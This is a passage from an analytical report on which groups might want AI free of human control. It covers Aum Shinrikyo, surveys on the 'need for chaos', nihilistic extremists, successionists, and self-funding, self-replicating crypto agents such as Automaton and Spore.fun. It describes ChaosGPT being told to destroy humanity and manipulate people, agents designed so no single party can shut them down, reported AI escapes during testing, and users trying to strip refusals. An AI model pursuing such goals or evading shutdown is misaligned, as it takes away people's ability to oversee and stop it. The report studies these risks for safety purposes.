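Aum's doctrine after 1990 required that some people survive Armageddon, so a weapon that killed everyone would have proved Asahara wrong. Aum's members also expected to govern after Armageddon. In June 1994 Aum declared its own government, with Asahara as "sacred ruler" and more than twenty ministries, including one for education, modelled on those of the Japanese state. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations concluded that Aum's leaders were willing to kill on a huge scale so that Aum could emerge as "the supreme power in Japan". The State Department's *Aum Supreme Truth (Aum)* (2000) described a group that aimed to take over Japan and then the world.

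The two sarin attacks had a narrower purpose, which was to protect Aum as an organisation. At Matsumoto it wanted to stop a court from ruling against it. In Tokyo it probably wanted to disrupt a police raid, though the World Religions and Spirituality Project says members may have seen the attack as the first act of their cosmic war. Aum also took some care of its people, giving the subway attackers an antidote afterwards. Most of the agents it worked on do not spread from person to person, so their effects stay roughly where they are released. The exception is Ebola, and if Aum had obtained the virus and started an outbreak, it could not have counted on sparing its own followers.

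The best evidence on the other side is the war Asahara had in mind. According to *A Review of the Question of WMD Terrorism* (2019), he hoped to start a war between the United States and Japan and topple the Japanese government. The State Department describes the war as a prophecy, in which the United States would begin Armageddon by attacking Japan. He may well have believed both that the war was coming and that he should hasten it. The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton, quoted by Apologetics Index, wrote of a self-assigned project of "making Armageddon happen". Asahara wanted to control how the catastrophe started, but he relied on prophecy for what followed. Aum could not have controlled such a war once it began, or kept the bombs away from its communes.

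Aum wanted to survive but was still careless. It released anthrax from the roof of its own building, and several members accidentally inhaled the material. They were unharmed only because the weapon did not work. Bleek thinks a group using Aum's methods with a potent agent would almost certainly have exposed its own people while making and releasing it.

Aum would therefore probably have wanted a controllable AI. Asahara claimed absolute truth and demanded total obedience, and a powerful AI that nobody controlled would have been a rival authority as well as a threat to his followers' lives. Aum's stake in control, the B + L of the earlier formula, would have been very large. The self-interest argument therefore seems to apply to Aum, the most notorious apocalyptic group on record.

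But Aum might have wanted control and still not taken the precautions needed to keep it. Disciples who exaggerated their progress with bacteria would presumably have told Asahara that the AI was obedient, so he would have seen no risk to guard against. A belief that prophecy protected the faithful would also have made the possible loss, L, look smaller. On this reading, Aum resembles a reckless developer more than someone who wants AI to be uncontrolled.

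Two circumstances could have changed what Aum wanted. If Asahara had come to see an escaped AI as the final war he had foretold, he might have released one deliberately, trusting that believers would survive. Desperation could also have changed Aum's aims. In March 1995 it expected to lose everything within days and used whatever it could produce in time. A group in that position has little to gain from control, so its B is small, and it might release an AI that it would have kept locked up a year earlier. Both possibilities are inferences from how Aum treated other weapons, but they suggest that an actor's attitude to control can change quickly, as Aum's whole doctrine did between 1988 and 1990.

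### Have people read too much into the case?

Aum greatly influenced American security policy. *Globally Aum* (Reader, 2012) describes how officials came to expect that future terrorism would be chemical or biological, indiscriminate and religious. Four months after the subway attack, the State Department's counterterrorism coordinator said that more such attacks were likely. Between 1998 and 2001 the US government spent billions of dollars preparing for them.

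In 1996 Marie Isabelle Chevrier and Raymond Zilinskas doubted that so much had changed. In 1999 David Rapoport argued that the idea that a threshold had been crossed was wildly inaccurate, and that the new spending was wasteful because conventional weapons remained the main danger. Susan Wright later described a "bandwagon" in Washington around the biological threat, with Aum as an important precedent. The attackers of 11 September 2001 then hijacked aircraft. Reader agrees that the Aum case had shaped what officials were looking for, but thinks it would be an overstatement to say that it directly helped the attackers succeed. He also thinks the officials were partly right, since al-Qaeda did combine religious motives with indiscriminate mass killing.

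*A Review of the Question of WMD Terrorism* is harsher. After Aum and the anthrax letters of 2001, which came from a highly trained researcher at a US biodefence laboratory, several prominent people predicted a mass-casualty attack with unconventional weapons within five or ten years. The review treats those forecasts as a failure of judgment and describes US government exercises on biological attacks as ranging from "very highly exaggerated to hysterical". It also criticises planning scenarios that Danzig proposed to the Department of Homeland Security in 2003.

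The two camps disagree more about what to conclude from Aum's weapons work than about what happened in its laboratories. Rosenau (2001), in *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program*, took the failure of such a rich and motivated group as evidence that mass-casualty bioterrorism is very demanding. By contrast, Kyle Olson, an American weapons expert who had predicted in January 1995 that the Tokyo subway would be the next target, told the Senate that if a group this inept could make chemical weapons in secret, others could too. Danzig compares the danger from cults to Russian roulette, in which most chambers are empty and one turns out to be loaded, but he leaves out the number of chambers, which matters most.

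### What carries over to AI

Aum alone is too little evidence to estimate how often such groups appear. If it is the only apocalyptic group since 1990 to have carried out an attack with a weapon of mass destruction, there has been one case in 36 years. If such groups appear at random at a steady rate, that is statistically compatible, at the usual 95% level, with anything from one group every six or seven years to one every 1,400 years. Even this range understates the uncertainty, because the period was set to begin in the year Aum started its programmes. A rate for groups that would misuse or release a dangerous AI would be more uncertain still.

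The organisational lessons carry over better. Asahara had to choose between people he trusted and people who knew the work, and secrecy kept him from hiring the second kind. A capable AI system could ease both problems by giving a small circle expertise without recruiting outsiders, and it would not compete with disciples for promotion. It might still flatter the leader, though, and advice cannot fully replace laboratory practice. Better advice would also have done little for people who released their poison even after seeing a colleague fall into it and survive.

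Aum's record in biology is also a poor guide to how such a group would fare with AI itself. People find out quickly when a program fails, and they can copy a finished system without learning how to build one. A group that could never have trained a powerful model might therefore still obtain one if others publish it or fail to protect it. But Aum lacked the help of a competent and loyal assistant, and only an AI that followed its instructions could have provided that.

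## Who welcomes chaos for its own sake, and how many are they?

In surveys from four English-speaking countries, between 3% and 10% of adults agreed with nearly every destructive statement. The share who mean it is probably much smaller, and very few of those people act. Aum Shinrikyo planned to govern whatever was left after Armageddon, but people who simply enjoy disorder, or who think it would be better if nobody existed, have no such plan, so they would have less to lose from an uncontrolled AI.

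### The need for chaos

Petersen, Osmundsen and Arceneaux (2023), in *The “Need for Chaos” and Motivations to Share Hostile Political Rumors*, measured how strongly Americans feel a need for chaos, which they define as a wish to destroy the established order so that something new can begin. They ran eight surveys between 2018 and 2022, with 10,921 people in total. For their main measure, people rate seven statements from strong disagreement to strong agreement. Most people reject nearly all of them. In the first survey, of 1,004 adults, the average score was 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 1.

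An average cannot show how many people hold the attitude strongly. In *Some people just want to watch the world burn*, Arceneaux, Gravelle and colleagues put the same seven statements to about 12,000 people in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia in late 2018 and early 2019. They then sorted people statistically by the pattern of their answers and found four groups. The table shortens the statements and gives each group's average answer, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree).

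| Statement | Low Chaos | Rebuilders | Medium Chaos | High Chaos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural disasters abroad give me a kick | 1.15 | 2.06 | 3.54 | 6.05 |
| I fantasise about a disaster killing most people so that a few can start again | 1.30 | 3.48 | 3.70 | 6.09 |
| Society should be burned to the ground | 1.20 | 3.90 | 3.69 | 6.11 |
| When I think of our institutions, I think "let them all burn" | 1.80 | 4.40 | 3.90 | 5.90 |
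| We can't fix our social institutions and need to start over | 2.26 | 4.34 | 3.92 | 5.69 |
| I need chaos around me or I get bored | 1.43 | 2.49 | 3.69 | 5.99 |
| I sometimes feel like destroying beautiful things | 1.07 | 1.29 | 4.14 | 6.57 |
| **Share of adults, by country** | 60–70% | 8–13% | 15–21% | 3–10% |

The Rebuilders have some sympathy for tearing down institutions but almost none for destroying things for pleasure. Only the High Chaos group fits the popular image of people who want to watch the world burn. This group made up 3% of the British sample, 5% of the American, 8% of the Australian and 10% of the Canadian. Science News' *Why some chaos-seekers just want to watch the world burn* reports about 15% for the United States, which matches the High Chaos group and the Rebuilders combined, and two thirds of those people are Rebuilders.

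Even the High Chaos answers are not evidence that respondents want human extinction. None of the seven statements mentions killing everyone, and in the only one about mass death, a small group survives to start again, much as RISE and Aum imagined.

### Who scores high, and what they do

Petersen and colleagues trace the need for chaos to a craving for status combined with feeling shut out. People willing to take large risks for status scored higher, and so did lonely people. The link with status-seeking disappeared among people who were not lonely or who placed themselves near the top of society. People's fear of losing their own position predicted the attitude better than any worry about their group's. Black men had the highest average score, at 0.30, and white women the lowest, at 0.22. White men averaged 0.25, but their scores rose more steeply than other people's with most kinds of status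 worry.

On this account, most chaos-seekers want to improve their own standing once the old hierarchy has gone. That gives them a reason to want AI to be controllable, because an AI that answered to nobody would have no reason to raise their standing and might leave them worse off.

Petersen and colleagues linked need for chaos mainly to sharing hostile political rumours. People's stated willingness to share them rose by about 10 percentage points with each standard deviation increase in need for chaos (4 to 19 points, depending on the survey). High scorers were willing to spread rumours about both main American parties, including the one they supported. They tended to want to mobilise people against groups they disliked or to amuse their friends, and were slightly less likely than others to choose a rumour because it seemed true.

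In a later study of conspiracy theories on social media, researchers concluded that the roles of chaos and partisanship were "perhaps more nuanced" than earlier work had suggested, according to PsyPost's *The need for chaos is linked to the sharing of conspiracy theories* (2023).

Landry, Druckman and Willer (2023), in *Need for Chaos and Dehumanization Are Robustly Associated with Support for Partisan Violence*, also found a consistent link between the attitude and support for violence against political opponents. In the four-country study, Americans in the High Chaos group rated their chance of joining an illegal protest almost three points higher, on a scale from 0 to 10, than those in the Low Chaos group. In Britain, the difference was about one point. But people can also express the attitude through ordinary politics. Young and Arceneaux, in *A need for chaos powers some Americans’ support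 for Elon Musk*, connect it with approval of Musk's cuts to the US government in 2025.

### Do people mean what they tick?

Petersen and colleagues acknowledge that they rely on people's own reports of their motives. A more basic problem is that all seven statements point the same way, so anyone who tends to agree with whatever they read will look like a chaos-seeker. When a group is only 3 or 5% of a sample, a few careless or joking participants can make up much of it. Arceneaux and colleagues found signs of this in their Medium Chaos group, whose American and British members tended to admit that they did not take surveys seriously. They largely set that group aside but kept the High Chaos group, whose members agreed almost equally with statements about enjoying destruction and statements about rebuilding, as would someone who agreed with everything.

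To catch such people, Petersen and colleagues added two statements in favour of order to some of their surveys. The spread of scores barely changed, which seemed reassuring. Bertrams and Krispenz (2026), in *Initial examination of the Need for Chaos (Revised) Scale in German*, later tested all nine statements on 817 German speakers and found that the two extra ones were only weakly related to the rest. This casts some doubt on the check, since someone can dislike talk of rules and order without wanting anything destroyed.

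The German results support the general idea of a need for chaos. People who agreed with one of the original seven statements tended to agree with the others, and high scorers were more likely to justify political violence. In an exploratory analysis, enjoying destruction and wanting to rebuild also emerged as separate but strongly related attitudes.

However, nobody in the German sample scored as high as the typical High Chaos member. About 75% of participants averaged below 2 out of 7, and the highest average was 5.29, compared with about 6.1 for the High Chaos group in the earlier study. If that group made up 3 to 10% of German speakers too, a sample of this size should have included roughly 25 to 80 of them. The comparison is imperfect because the participants were volunteers on a paid research website and leaned slightly to the left. But Bertrams and Krispenz removed people who failed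 an attention check or admitted to answering carelessly, which may partly explain why the extreme scores were missing.

Researchers who study political violence have had the same argument. In *American Support for Political Violence is Low*, Westwood, Grimmer and colleagues (2021) disputed surveys in which up to 44% of Americans appeared to support such violence. They blamed much of the apparent support on vague questions and inattentive participants.

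### Nihilistic violent extremism

Police records cover people who have committed crimes or are suspected of them, so they avoid some of the problems with surveys. Since 2025, US authorities have used the category "nihilistic violent extremism" for crimes that stem mainly from hatred of society and a wish to make it collapse through indiscriminate chaos. The term first appeared in court documents in March 2025, according to the researcher Jacob Ware on a podcast from Lawfare, a website about national security law. The case concerned Nikita Casap, a 17-year-old whom federal authorities accused of murdering his parents to pay for a plot to assassinate President Trump.

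NCITE (2025), a counterterrorism research centre at the University of Nebraska Omaha, reported that the FBI had more than 250 open investigations into people affiliated with this kind of extremism. By December 2025 the FBI's figure was more than 350. A larger figure that has also circulated, 1,700, covers all domestic terrorism investigations. *FBI's Patel confirms 1,700 domestic terrorism cases being investigated* (Phillips, 2025) reports that FBI Director Kash Patel gave this total to the Senate in September 2025 and said nihilistic cases were "a large chunk" of it.

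Many of these cases involve 764, a loose international network of people who befriend children online and blackmail them. Its members do terrible harm, but coercing a child is very different from trying to end civilisation. Daily Wire's *FBI Sees Dramatic Increase in Arrests of Nihilistic Violent Extremism Individuals* reports that the FBI treats 764 as one part of the category, and that arrests in the category rose 490% in the 2025 fiscal year. Patel said arrests connected with 764 rose only 20%, according to the Washington Examiner's *FBI sees dramatic rise in ‘nihilistic violent extremism’ arrests this year*. The two figures are hard to reconcile if most of the cases involve 764. Part of the larger increase may come from the FBI applying a new label to crimes it would once have classified differently.

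An article in Just Security, an online law and policy journal, argues that the label's official definition is too broad yet misses much of the violence it is meant to describe. The journalist Klippenstein, in *Trump Agencies Fight War on Nihilism*, calls the label a euphemism that shifts attention away from right-wing extremism and white nationalist violence. The Casap case gives his complaint some support, because Casap allegedly wanted to start a revolution and "save the white race", which is a political programme with a clear idea of what should come afterwards.

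Supporters of the category can point to attackers who don't fit any other. Lawfare describes Desmond Holly, a 16-year-old who seriously wounded two students at his school before killing himself. He had praised far-right terrorists and engaged with an online comment containing a phrase common among "incels", a subculture of men who resent women for rejecting them, but neither influence seemed to be his main motive. Another Just Security article, *Nihilistic Violent Extremism*, welcomes the category as a valuable step forward for American counterterrorism.

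An independent count also suggests that the authorities are describing something real. *The 2025 Annual Review of Plots and Attacks Across the US* (2026), by ISD, a think tank that studies extremism, attributes 16 incidents, or 22% of the total, to nihilistic subcultures, more than to any other motive researchers could identify. Supporters of Islamic State came second with six. In about half of all incidents, the motive remained unclear. None of these figures, official or independent, counts people who want humanity to end.

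### The Palm Springs bombing

On 17 May 2025 Guy Edward Bartkus, a 25-year-old Californian, set off a car bomb at a fertility clinic in Palm Springs. According to the Department of Justice's *Washington State Man Arrested on Federal Charges Alleging He Provided Material Support*, Bartkus believed that nobody should be born without their consent and that it is best not to exist. The first belief is a form of antinatalism, the view that it is wrong to have children. The department calls the second "pro-mortalism". Most antinatalists want only to persuade others to stop having children.

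The explosion killed only Bartkus, who thought that no one should exist, but it injured other people and wrecked the building. Ding, Tucker and Offenhartz (2025) report in *Seattle man charged with supplying explosive chemicals to bomber of Palm Springs* that the clinic was closed at the time and no embryos were damaged.

Prosecutors charged Daniel Park, 32, with supplying materials for the bomb. Park shared these beliefs and had met Bartkus online. He died in federal custody on 24 June, according to *Suspected Accomplice of Palm Springs Bomber Dies After Being Found Unresponsive* (McLaughlin, 2025), so no court tested the allegations.

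The Department of Justice says that records from an AI chat application show Bartkus researching explosives about four months before the attack. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1104* lists the case but does not name the chatbot. It is unclear how much difference the chatbot made. Prosecutors alleged that Park had been buying and sending materials since October 2022, according to Straight Arrow News' *Fertility clinic bombing suspect dies in federal custody*. If so, preparations were under way more than two years before the recorded search.

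Bartkus's beliefs might have led him to welcome an AI that killed everyone, though, like the negative utilitarian, he would have had to worry about an AI that created new minds. But he apparently wanted the AI he had to answer his questions correctly, and an assistant that ignored him or pursued its own aims would have been useless to him.

### ChaosGPT

ChaosGPT, the best-known attempt to give an AI system a destructive goal, looked more like a stunt than a serious plot. An anonymous user set it up in April 2023 with instructions to destroy humanity, dominate the world, cause chaos, manipulate people and become immortal. It was a version of Auto-GPT, a free program that let OpenAI's language models pursue a goal through a series of steps. The user let it run without human approval of each step, despite a warning that this was risky. ChaosGPT searched the web for the most powerful weapons,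 made notes about a Soviet hydrogen bomb, and tried to enlist a second AI agent, which refused to help. It also posted threats on Twitter, which soon suspended the account. The project came to nothing because the program could do little besides search, write files and post messages, and the models of the time were poor at carrying out long plans.

No similar attempt since then appears to be well documented. That is only weak evidence that nobody has made one, because such an experiment costs little and someone serious about it would have no reason to publish it. A few months after ChaosGPT, Stone (2023) interviewed Gary Ackerman, co-author of *Existential Terrorism*, in *Assessing The Risks of Existential Terrorism and AI*. Ackerman said that terrorists creating a malevolent AI and telling it to destroy humanity was highly speculative and perhaps extremely difficult, partly because no existing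 AI could do it. That reason is weaker now because AI agents have become far more capable.

Ackerman thought terrorists were much more likely to act as spoilers, his term for people who sabotage the protection against an existing danger. One of his examples is removing the safeguards that keep an existing AI from going rogue. A spoiler would not need to build an AI or give it a goal, so the role better suits someone who wants disorder and has no particular outcome in mind.

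### From attitude to act

The High Chaos group, at five per cent of American adults, is about 13 million people. By comparison, there have been a few hundred FBI investigations, and ISD counted 16 incidents in 2025, or one for every 800,000 people in the group. If nine in ten of the group were joking or answering carelessly, the ratio would still be one in 80,000. These figures are only a rough guide, but no plausible correction would close so large a gap. The surveys covered adults, while many of the suspects and attackers are teenagers, and some people with the attitude commit crimes that nobody classes as nihilistic.

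Surveys of political violence show a similar drop between approving of violence and being willing to commit it. *Views on democracy and political violence in the United States in 2025* (Wintemute, Robinson and colleagues, 2026) found that 35.6% of Americans thought violence was usually or always justified for at least one of 20 political aims. Only 2 to 3% said they were very or completely willing to use it themselves over the government's enforcement of its policies. An earlier national survey, *Party affiliation, political ideology, views on democracy and society*, also found that most people who endorsed political violence were unwilling to take part in it.

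Fewer still could keep up a difficult technical project. Bertrams and Krispenz found that people with a high need for chaos tended to have less self-control, including less ability to work towards long-term goals. The correlation was moderate (−0.27), so there will be exceptions. Loneliness makes it harder to find collaborators, and Petersen and colleagues point out that different groups of chaos-seekers are often political enemies. Bartkus did find someone to help him, and he set off one car bomb. Aum had money, laboratories and a doctrine that held its members together for years, but its biological weapons still failed. An AI agent that could complete a long project by itself would weaken this protection, because the person would only need to start it.

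Most people who welcome chaos would probably not think about controlling an AI. In the earlier formula, B + L is close to zero for someone who enjoys any kind of destruction, so they would not give up even an afternoon to make an AI safer. Those who hope to gain status from disorder have more to lose, but they would need to think several steps ahead to see it. Nearly all of these people would be using a system that someone else had built, with the developer's controls already in place. They would notice those controls mainly when the AI refused a request, and would then try to remove the refusal while still expecting the AI to do as they asked.

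## Who deliberately builds AI that answers to no one?

A few developers, mostly in the cryptocurrency business, have built AI agents that are supposed to run without a human in charge. The best-documented ones did not achieve this, because they relied on models, machines and websites that other people could switch off, and their makers kept some control. A separate group, the successionists, think it acceptable or good for AI to replace humanity. Some influential people have expressed sympathy for this view, but there is little public evidence that it has changed how anyone builds AI.

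### How Automaton is meant to support itself

In February 2026, ForkLog reported that a developer known as Sigil had announced an AI agent that could support itself financially, improve itself and make copies of itself. Conway Research's *Automaton* is free for anyone to download. When someone starts the program, it creates a cryptocurrency wallet, obtains an access key for paid computing services and begins following an opening instruction from that person, its "creator". It then runs in a loop in which a language model receives a summary of the agent's situation, including how much money is left, and chooses the next step. The program carries out that step with tools such as a command line and returns the result to the model.

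The agent is supposed to earn the money for its computing through work that people pay for voluntarily. As its balance falls, it switches to a cheaper model and drops nonessential tasks, and it stops when the balance reaches zero. An agent with money to spare can set up a new machine, fund a second wallet, write an opening instruction and start a copy of itself. It can also edit its own code while running.

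Sigil meant to constrain these agents with three laws. The first forbids harming people and overrides everything else, including the agent's survival. The second requires honest work, and the third forbids deception and gives the creator full rights to audit the agent. The agent is not supposed to be able to change these laws, and every copy inherits them. But the program is open source, so a person can rewrite the laws before starting an agent. The documentation also reports no test of whether an agent about to run out of money would obey the laws.

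Automaton therefore gives up day-to-day supervision and makes human direction optional, but it still treats alignment as necessary and tries to fix the agent's values.

### What Automaton still depends on

Three of the four language models named in Automaton's documentation belong to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which can refuse to serve a customer. The fourth, Kimi K2.5, is an open-weight model, so an agent could in principle run it on any suitable machine. The agents run on a hosting service called Conway Cloud. Sigil, who invented the agents, says he bought its servers, so he can also shut the agents down. The agents pay in stablecoins, cryptocurrencies tied to the value of ordinary money, and the companies that issue the main stablecoins can freeze the funds in a particular wallet.

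*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of the field, separates two meanings of autonomy that such projects tend to conflate. An agent has "intelligence autonomy" if it can decide for itself what to do, and "execution autonomy" if nobody can stop it from running. Many modern agents have considerable intelligence autonomy but little execution autonomy. A wallet provides neither, since an operator can still shut down the models or servers the agent needs.

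Automaton's documentation gives no figures for what its agents have earned, how many copies they have made or how long any have lasted. An agent's creator can use a command to add money, so even a long-lived agent would not prove that the design works. The project attracted interest, with 4,524 stars (a form of bookmark) on the code-sharing site GitHub about three months after it began, according to SourcePulse's *automaton by Conway-Research*. Some of the interest was financial. PANews described a crypto token that was said to pass part of its trading fees to Sigil.

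Other projects have advertised features before building them. *TEE.CEO* describes an agent from a 2024 programming contest that "lives and dies by her compute credits", but says the credits are still under development.

### What happened to Spore.fun

Spore.fun is much better documented. For *Spore in the Wild*, Hu and Rong (2025) followed its agents for four months and interviewed its core developers. Marvin Tong and the team at Phala Network, a computing company, launched the project on 25 December 2024 as a kind of evolution experiment. Each agent issues a meme coin, a cryptocurrency that people buy mainly to speculate, promotes it on the social network X, and rents computing power with the proceeds. If the coin's total value reaches $500,000, the agent copies itself with small random changes to its settings. If the coin doesn't reach that value in time, for example within 14 days, the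 agent is supposed to shut itself down.

The project's creed was that only AI should create AI. Phala advertised agents that would evolve "without human intervention" and help bring about artificial general intelligence, AI that can match people at most kinds of intellectual work.

The agents ran inside trusted execution environments, sealed areas of a computer chip that hide a program and its passwords even from the machine's owner. This was meant to stop anyone, including the developers, from taking the agent's money or posting in its name. Nous Research's *Setting your pet rock free* describes an earlier "social experiment" that used the same technique to give an agent sole control of its own Twitter account. The sealed area protects only secrets, so the machine's owner can still turn off the power.

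The basic system worked, with agents issuing coins, posting, paying for computing and copying themselves when their coins reached the target. The original agent had two offspring, Adam and Eve, and the next three generations had six, four and one. The average number of offspring per agent fell from 3 to about 0.67 and then 0.25, and a population shrinks when that average stays below one. By 18 May 2025, only the original agent was still running, with about $114,000 in its wallet.

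People also intervened much more than the creed allowed. Traders known as snipers used bots to buy new coins the moment they appeared, which wiped out some early agents. The developers wrote two rounds of defences to keep the experiment going. Other people repeated insults to the agents until the insults filled the agents' stored memories and the agents began to echo them. X limited how often the agents could post and could suspend their accounts. The developers could also end any agent with a kill switch.

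Spore.fun shows that an agent can hold money, spend it and start copies of itself. It is much weaker evidence that an agent can earn enough to support itself, because the money came from speculators during a craze for such coins. Still, computing providers do not care where the money comes from. If the surviving agent could have spent its whole balance on a model that cost a dollar an hour, it could have run for 13 years without earning anything more. A rich backer could keep an agent running just as long by donating the same amount.

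### How close is a self-sovereign agent?

In *Self-Sovereign Agent*, Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) define such an agent as a persistent AI system that can get and spend the resources it needs, and can plan and act through digital interfaces, without continuing human involvement. It must be able to work without real-time oversight, fund itself without a fixed sponsor, move or copy itself so that no single actor can easily shut it down, and adapt when conditions change. They describe four levels of progress toward such an agent.

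| Level | What the agent can do | What can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Carry out long tasks using a sponsor's money and accounts | The sponsor ends the program or withdraws access |
| 2 | Earn enough to cover its own costs | The host shuts down its machine, however much money it has |
| 3 | Start copies on other machines without help | Others shut copies down faster than new ones start |
| 4 | Change its methods and code to get round obstacles | Probably only several companies or governments acting together |

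Level 2 requires expected income to cover the cost of models, tools, servers, transaction fees and failed attempts. Level 3 requires new copies to start faster than people can take them down. Spore.fun's original agent arguably reached level 2 for a few months. Its offspring did not reach level 3, since the family dwindled even with developers protecting it.

Qu and colleagues assume that the agent keeps the top-level goal its developer gave it, such as surviving or making money. Such an agent would be uncontrollable without being misaligned.

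It was still unclear in spring 2026 whether agents could cover their own costs, and two versions of the paper give different readings of the evidence. The March version reports that agents can do so on a range of benchmark tasks, but warns that isolated tasks are much easier than running a business in an open market. Qu and colleagues' April version stresses the Remote Labor Index, a test built from real freelance projects, on which even leading agents had succeeded only 2.5% of the time. Agents have become much more capable since that result.

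An example in the paper shows how thin the margins could be. A developer reported that an agent had published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. At the paper's figure of about a dollar an hour for a cheap model, a week of continuous use would cost $168, leaving $32 for everything else, although an agent that writes blog posts does not need to run all the time.

Other barriers come from people who do not want such agents around. Websites ask users to prove they are human and ban accounts that look automated. Criminals can trick an agent into sending them its money. A profitable line of work may also disappear, and an agent that rewrites its own methods in response may make them worse. Better models will help with some of this, but they won't give an agent a passport or a bank account.

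*Toward Web 4.0* (2026), a survey of AI agents on blockchains, found that agents funding their own operations were among the rarest kinds. It also called these gaps "opportunity-rich", so such agents may not stay rare. *Sovereign Agents*, a 2026 report from the think tank CNAS, warns more urgently that if such agents "are not already possible, they will be soon" (quoted in Hermes, *Guilty On Two Counts*, 2026).

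### Why would anyone let go?

Someone who wants to make money from an agent has an obvious reason to keep control of it. Qu and colleagues describe three ways to handle the income when an agent copies itself. Each copy can keep everything it earns, all the copies can share a wallet with the developer, or each can keep a private wallet and pay the developer a kind of tax. They expect the shared and taxed arrangements to appear first because those benefit developers, which is what the self-interest argument predicts. A shared wallet also lets the developer stop the agents by withdrawing their funds.

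But Qu and colleagues also argue that independence can be profitable. If a website bans an agent or a cloud company raises its prices, an agent that can move elsewhere keeps earning money. A developer might therefore want an agent that only they can stop. But if an agent can survive the loss of any one host, its developer may also struggle to shut it down, unless they have built in a way to do so.

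Giving up control of an agent could also protect its developer from blame. The law generally holds developers and operators responsible for what their software does, but tracing an agent back to an anonymous person years later could be very hard. That reduces the developer's own loss, L in the earlier formula, without reducing the harm to anyone else.

Some people may want to give up control of their AI completely. The most direct testimony comes from Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy who worked in the White House in 2025. In 2026 he wrote in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, that he had met people, "some of them quite well-resourced", who told him they intended to release swarms of self-sovereign agents. Some saw this as performance art. Others were fanatically committed to the belief that computation is only mathematics and so can never be unsafe.

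Ball gives no names or numbers and doesn't indicate how far the plans had got. People often tell writers about projects and then never carry them out. The story also suits his larger argument that self-sovereign agents are inevitable. But he has no obvious reason to invent it. He thinks people may one day regard such releases as crimes, and he apologises in the same essay for having avoided the subject.

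The motives Ball describes also fit the public record. Hu and Rong report that Truth Terminal, a chatbot that obtained $50,000 in Bitcoin from the investor Marc Andreessen, began as performance art. Qu and colleagues expect some developers to release agents as open-ended experiments. This makes it quite believable that people with these intentions exist. Ball's account is much weaker evidence of how many there are or whether they could build what they describe.

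The artists and the believers would respond differently to safety work. For an artist, the absence of control may be the whole point, in which case B + L is negative and even an off switch that took no effort to add would spoil the piece. The believers know they would lose control but expect no harm from it, so their L is about zero. Evidence of serious damage by earlier agents could change their minds, if they are less fanatical than Ball thinks. Either group might still accept an easy way to give an agent decent values, as Sigil tried to do with his three laws.

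Their releases would be deliberate, unlike the escapes during testing that four AI companies disclosed in summer 2026, according to CNAS.

### People who think AI should inherit the world

Successionists reject permanent human control because they think that AI could become more valuable than humanity, or at least that humanity has no right to stand in its way.

The best-known example is Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, but he does not seem to have set out his views in public, and we know them mostly through other people. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) repeats the story that in 2015 Page accused Elon Musk of "speciesism" for objecting to digital minds taking over. In his book *Life 3.0* (2017), the physicist Max Tegmark describes an argument between the two men and says Page thought that digital life was the natural next step in cosmic evolution, and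 that the outcome would almost certainly be good if people let digital minds be free. Musk has often told the story to explain why he helped found OpenAI as a rival to Google, so he is not a neutral witness.

Richard Sutton shared the 2024 Turing Award, computing's most prestigious prize, for his work on reinforcement learning, in which an AI learns from rewards. In a 2023 talk called *AI Succession*, he argued that people should prepare for AI to succeed humanity and should not fear it. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he gave his reasoning in four steps: humanity has no single authority that could hold everyone back, researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works, they will not stop at the human level, and the most intelligent beings will tend to gain power and resources over time.

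This is mainly a prediction, and someone could accept every step and still be horrified. Sutton adds the value judgment that people can choose to see such beings as their offspring and take pride in them. He also told Patel that change should be voluntary. But he is hostile to much of what others call AI safety. In talks in 2025, he compared demands for central control of AI with demands for central control of people, and said both come from fear.

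Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher, has organised events for people interested in such ideas. A WIRED report from June 2025, excerpted by the Center for Genetics and Society, describes a gathering in a $30 million San Francisco mansion about a "Worthy Successor", an intelligence so capable and wise that people would gladly let it decide the future of life. A Vox reporter attended another in New York that September and met staff from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. One researcher from a major AI company told the reporter he would be fine with humans not surviving, because AI systems have learned from human writing and the human spirit would in some sense live on.

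Vox concludes that successionism is no longer a fringe view. It has stronger evidence that the view has reached important places than that many people hold it. Attending an event does not mean agreeing with it, and one of the New York speakers, the former congressman Brad Carson, came to argue that AI should remain a tool. Faggella told him that he was in "probably the only room in the country" where most people disagreed with him, which would make the view rare almost everywhere else.

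Vox also counts admirers of effective accelerationism, or e/acc, a movement that wants to develop AI as fast as possible. Its founder, Guillaume Verdon, has written that the movement has no particular allegiance to biological life. But Andreessen's praise for its thinkers, or the label "e/acc" in an investor's online profile, may show only enthusiasm for technology and dislike of regulation. Neither Vox nor WIRED provides a survey showing how many AI developers would accept human extinction.

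### Accepting replacement and skipping safety work

Someone can believe that AI should eventually replace humanity and still want safeguards on the next model. Faggella wants a "worthy" successor, which is a demanding standard. He compares consciousness to a flame that humanity carries and that AI might carry further. On his view, the flame would go out if a powerful AI with no experiences replaced humanity. A successionist who takes this seriously has good reason to test an AI carefully before handing over anything.

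At the New York event, a biologist told Vox that he would like people to first have AI work out how to merge with humans, and then "take it off the leash". That plan needs an obedient AI at the start, so people would have to use methods that make AI reliable, then deliberately stop using the ones that keep it under human control.

The danger is greater with people who think almost any sufficiently intelligent AI would be a worthy successor. Page reportedly expected a good outcome if digital minds were free, and Verdon writes of "having faith" in the universe's drive toward more intelligence. Someone this confident sees little difference between a careful handover and an accident, so their B + L is small.

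Successionist beliefs could also matter without anyone intending to release an AI. Suppose a developer is deciding whether to build a risky system at all, and compares building it with doing nothing. Using the earlier symbols, the developer expects to benefit when (1 − p)B is larger than pL, which means that the chance of losing control, p, must be below

B / (B + L)

If a developer thinks losing control would be nine times as bad as success would be good, they would accept up to a 10% risk of losing it. If they think the loss would be only as bad as success would be good, perhaps because they see some value in an AI takeover itself, they would accept up to 50%. A developer with this second view would still prefer to keep control, and would look like any other reckless developer to outsiders.

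### Has the belief changed anyone's engineering?

There seems to be no documented case of an engineer at a major AI company removing or weakening a safeguard because of successionist beliefs. Google's record under Page points mildly the other way. In 2016, while Page ran Google's parent company, a researcher at its subsidiary DeepMind co-wrote *Safely Interruptible Agents*, a paper on how to stop AI agents from learning to avoid being switched off. Page may not have been involved, but his reported views did not prevent the work.

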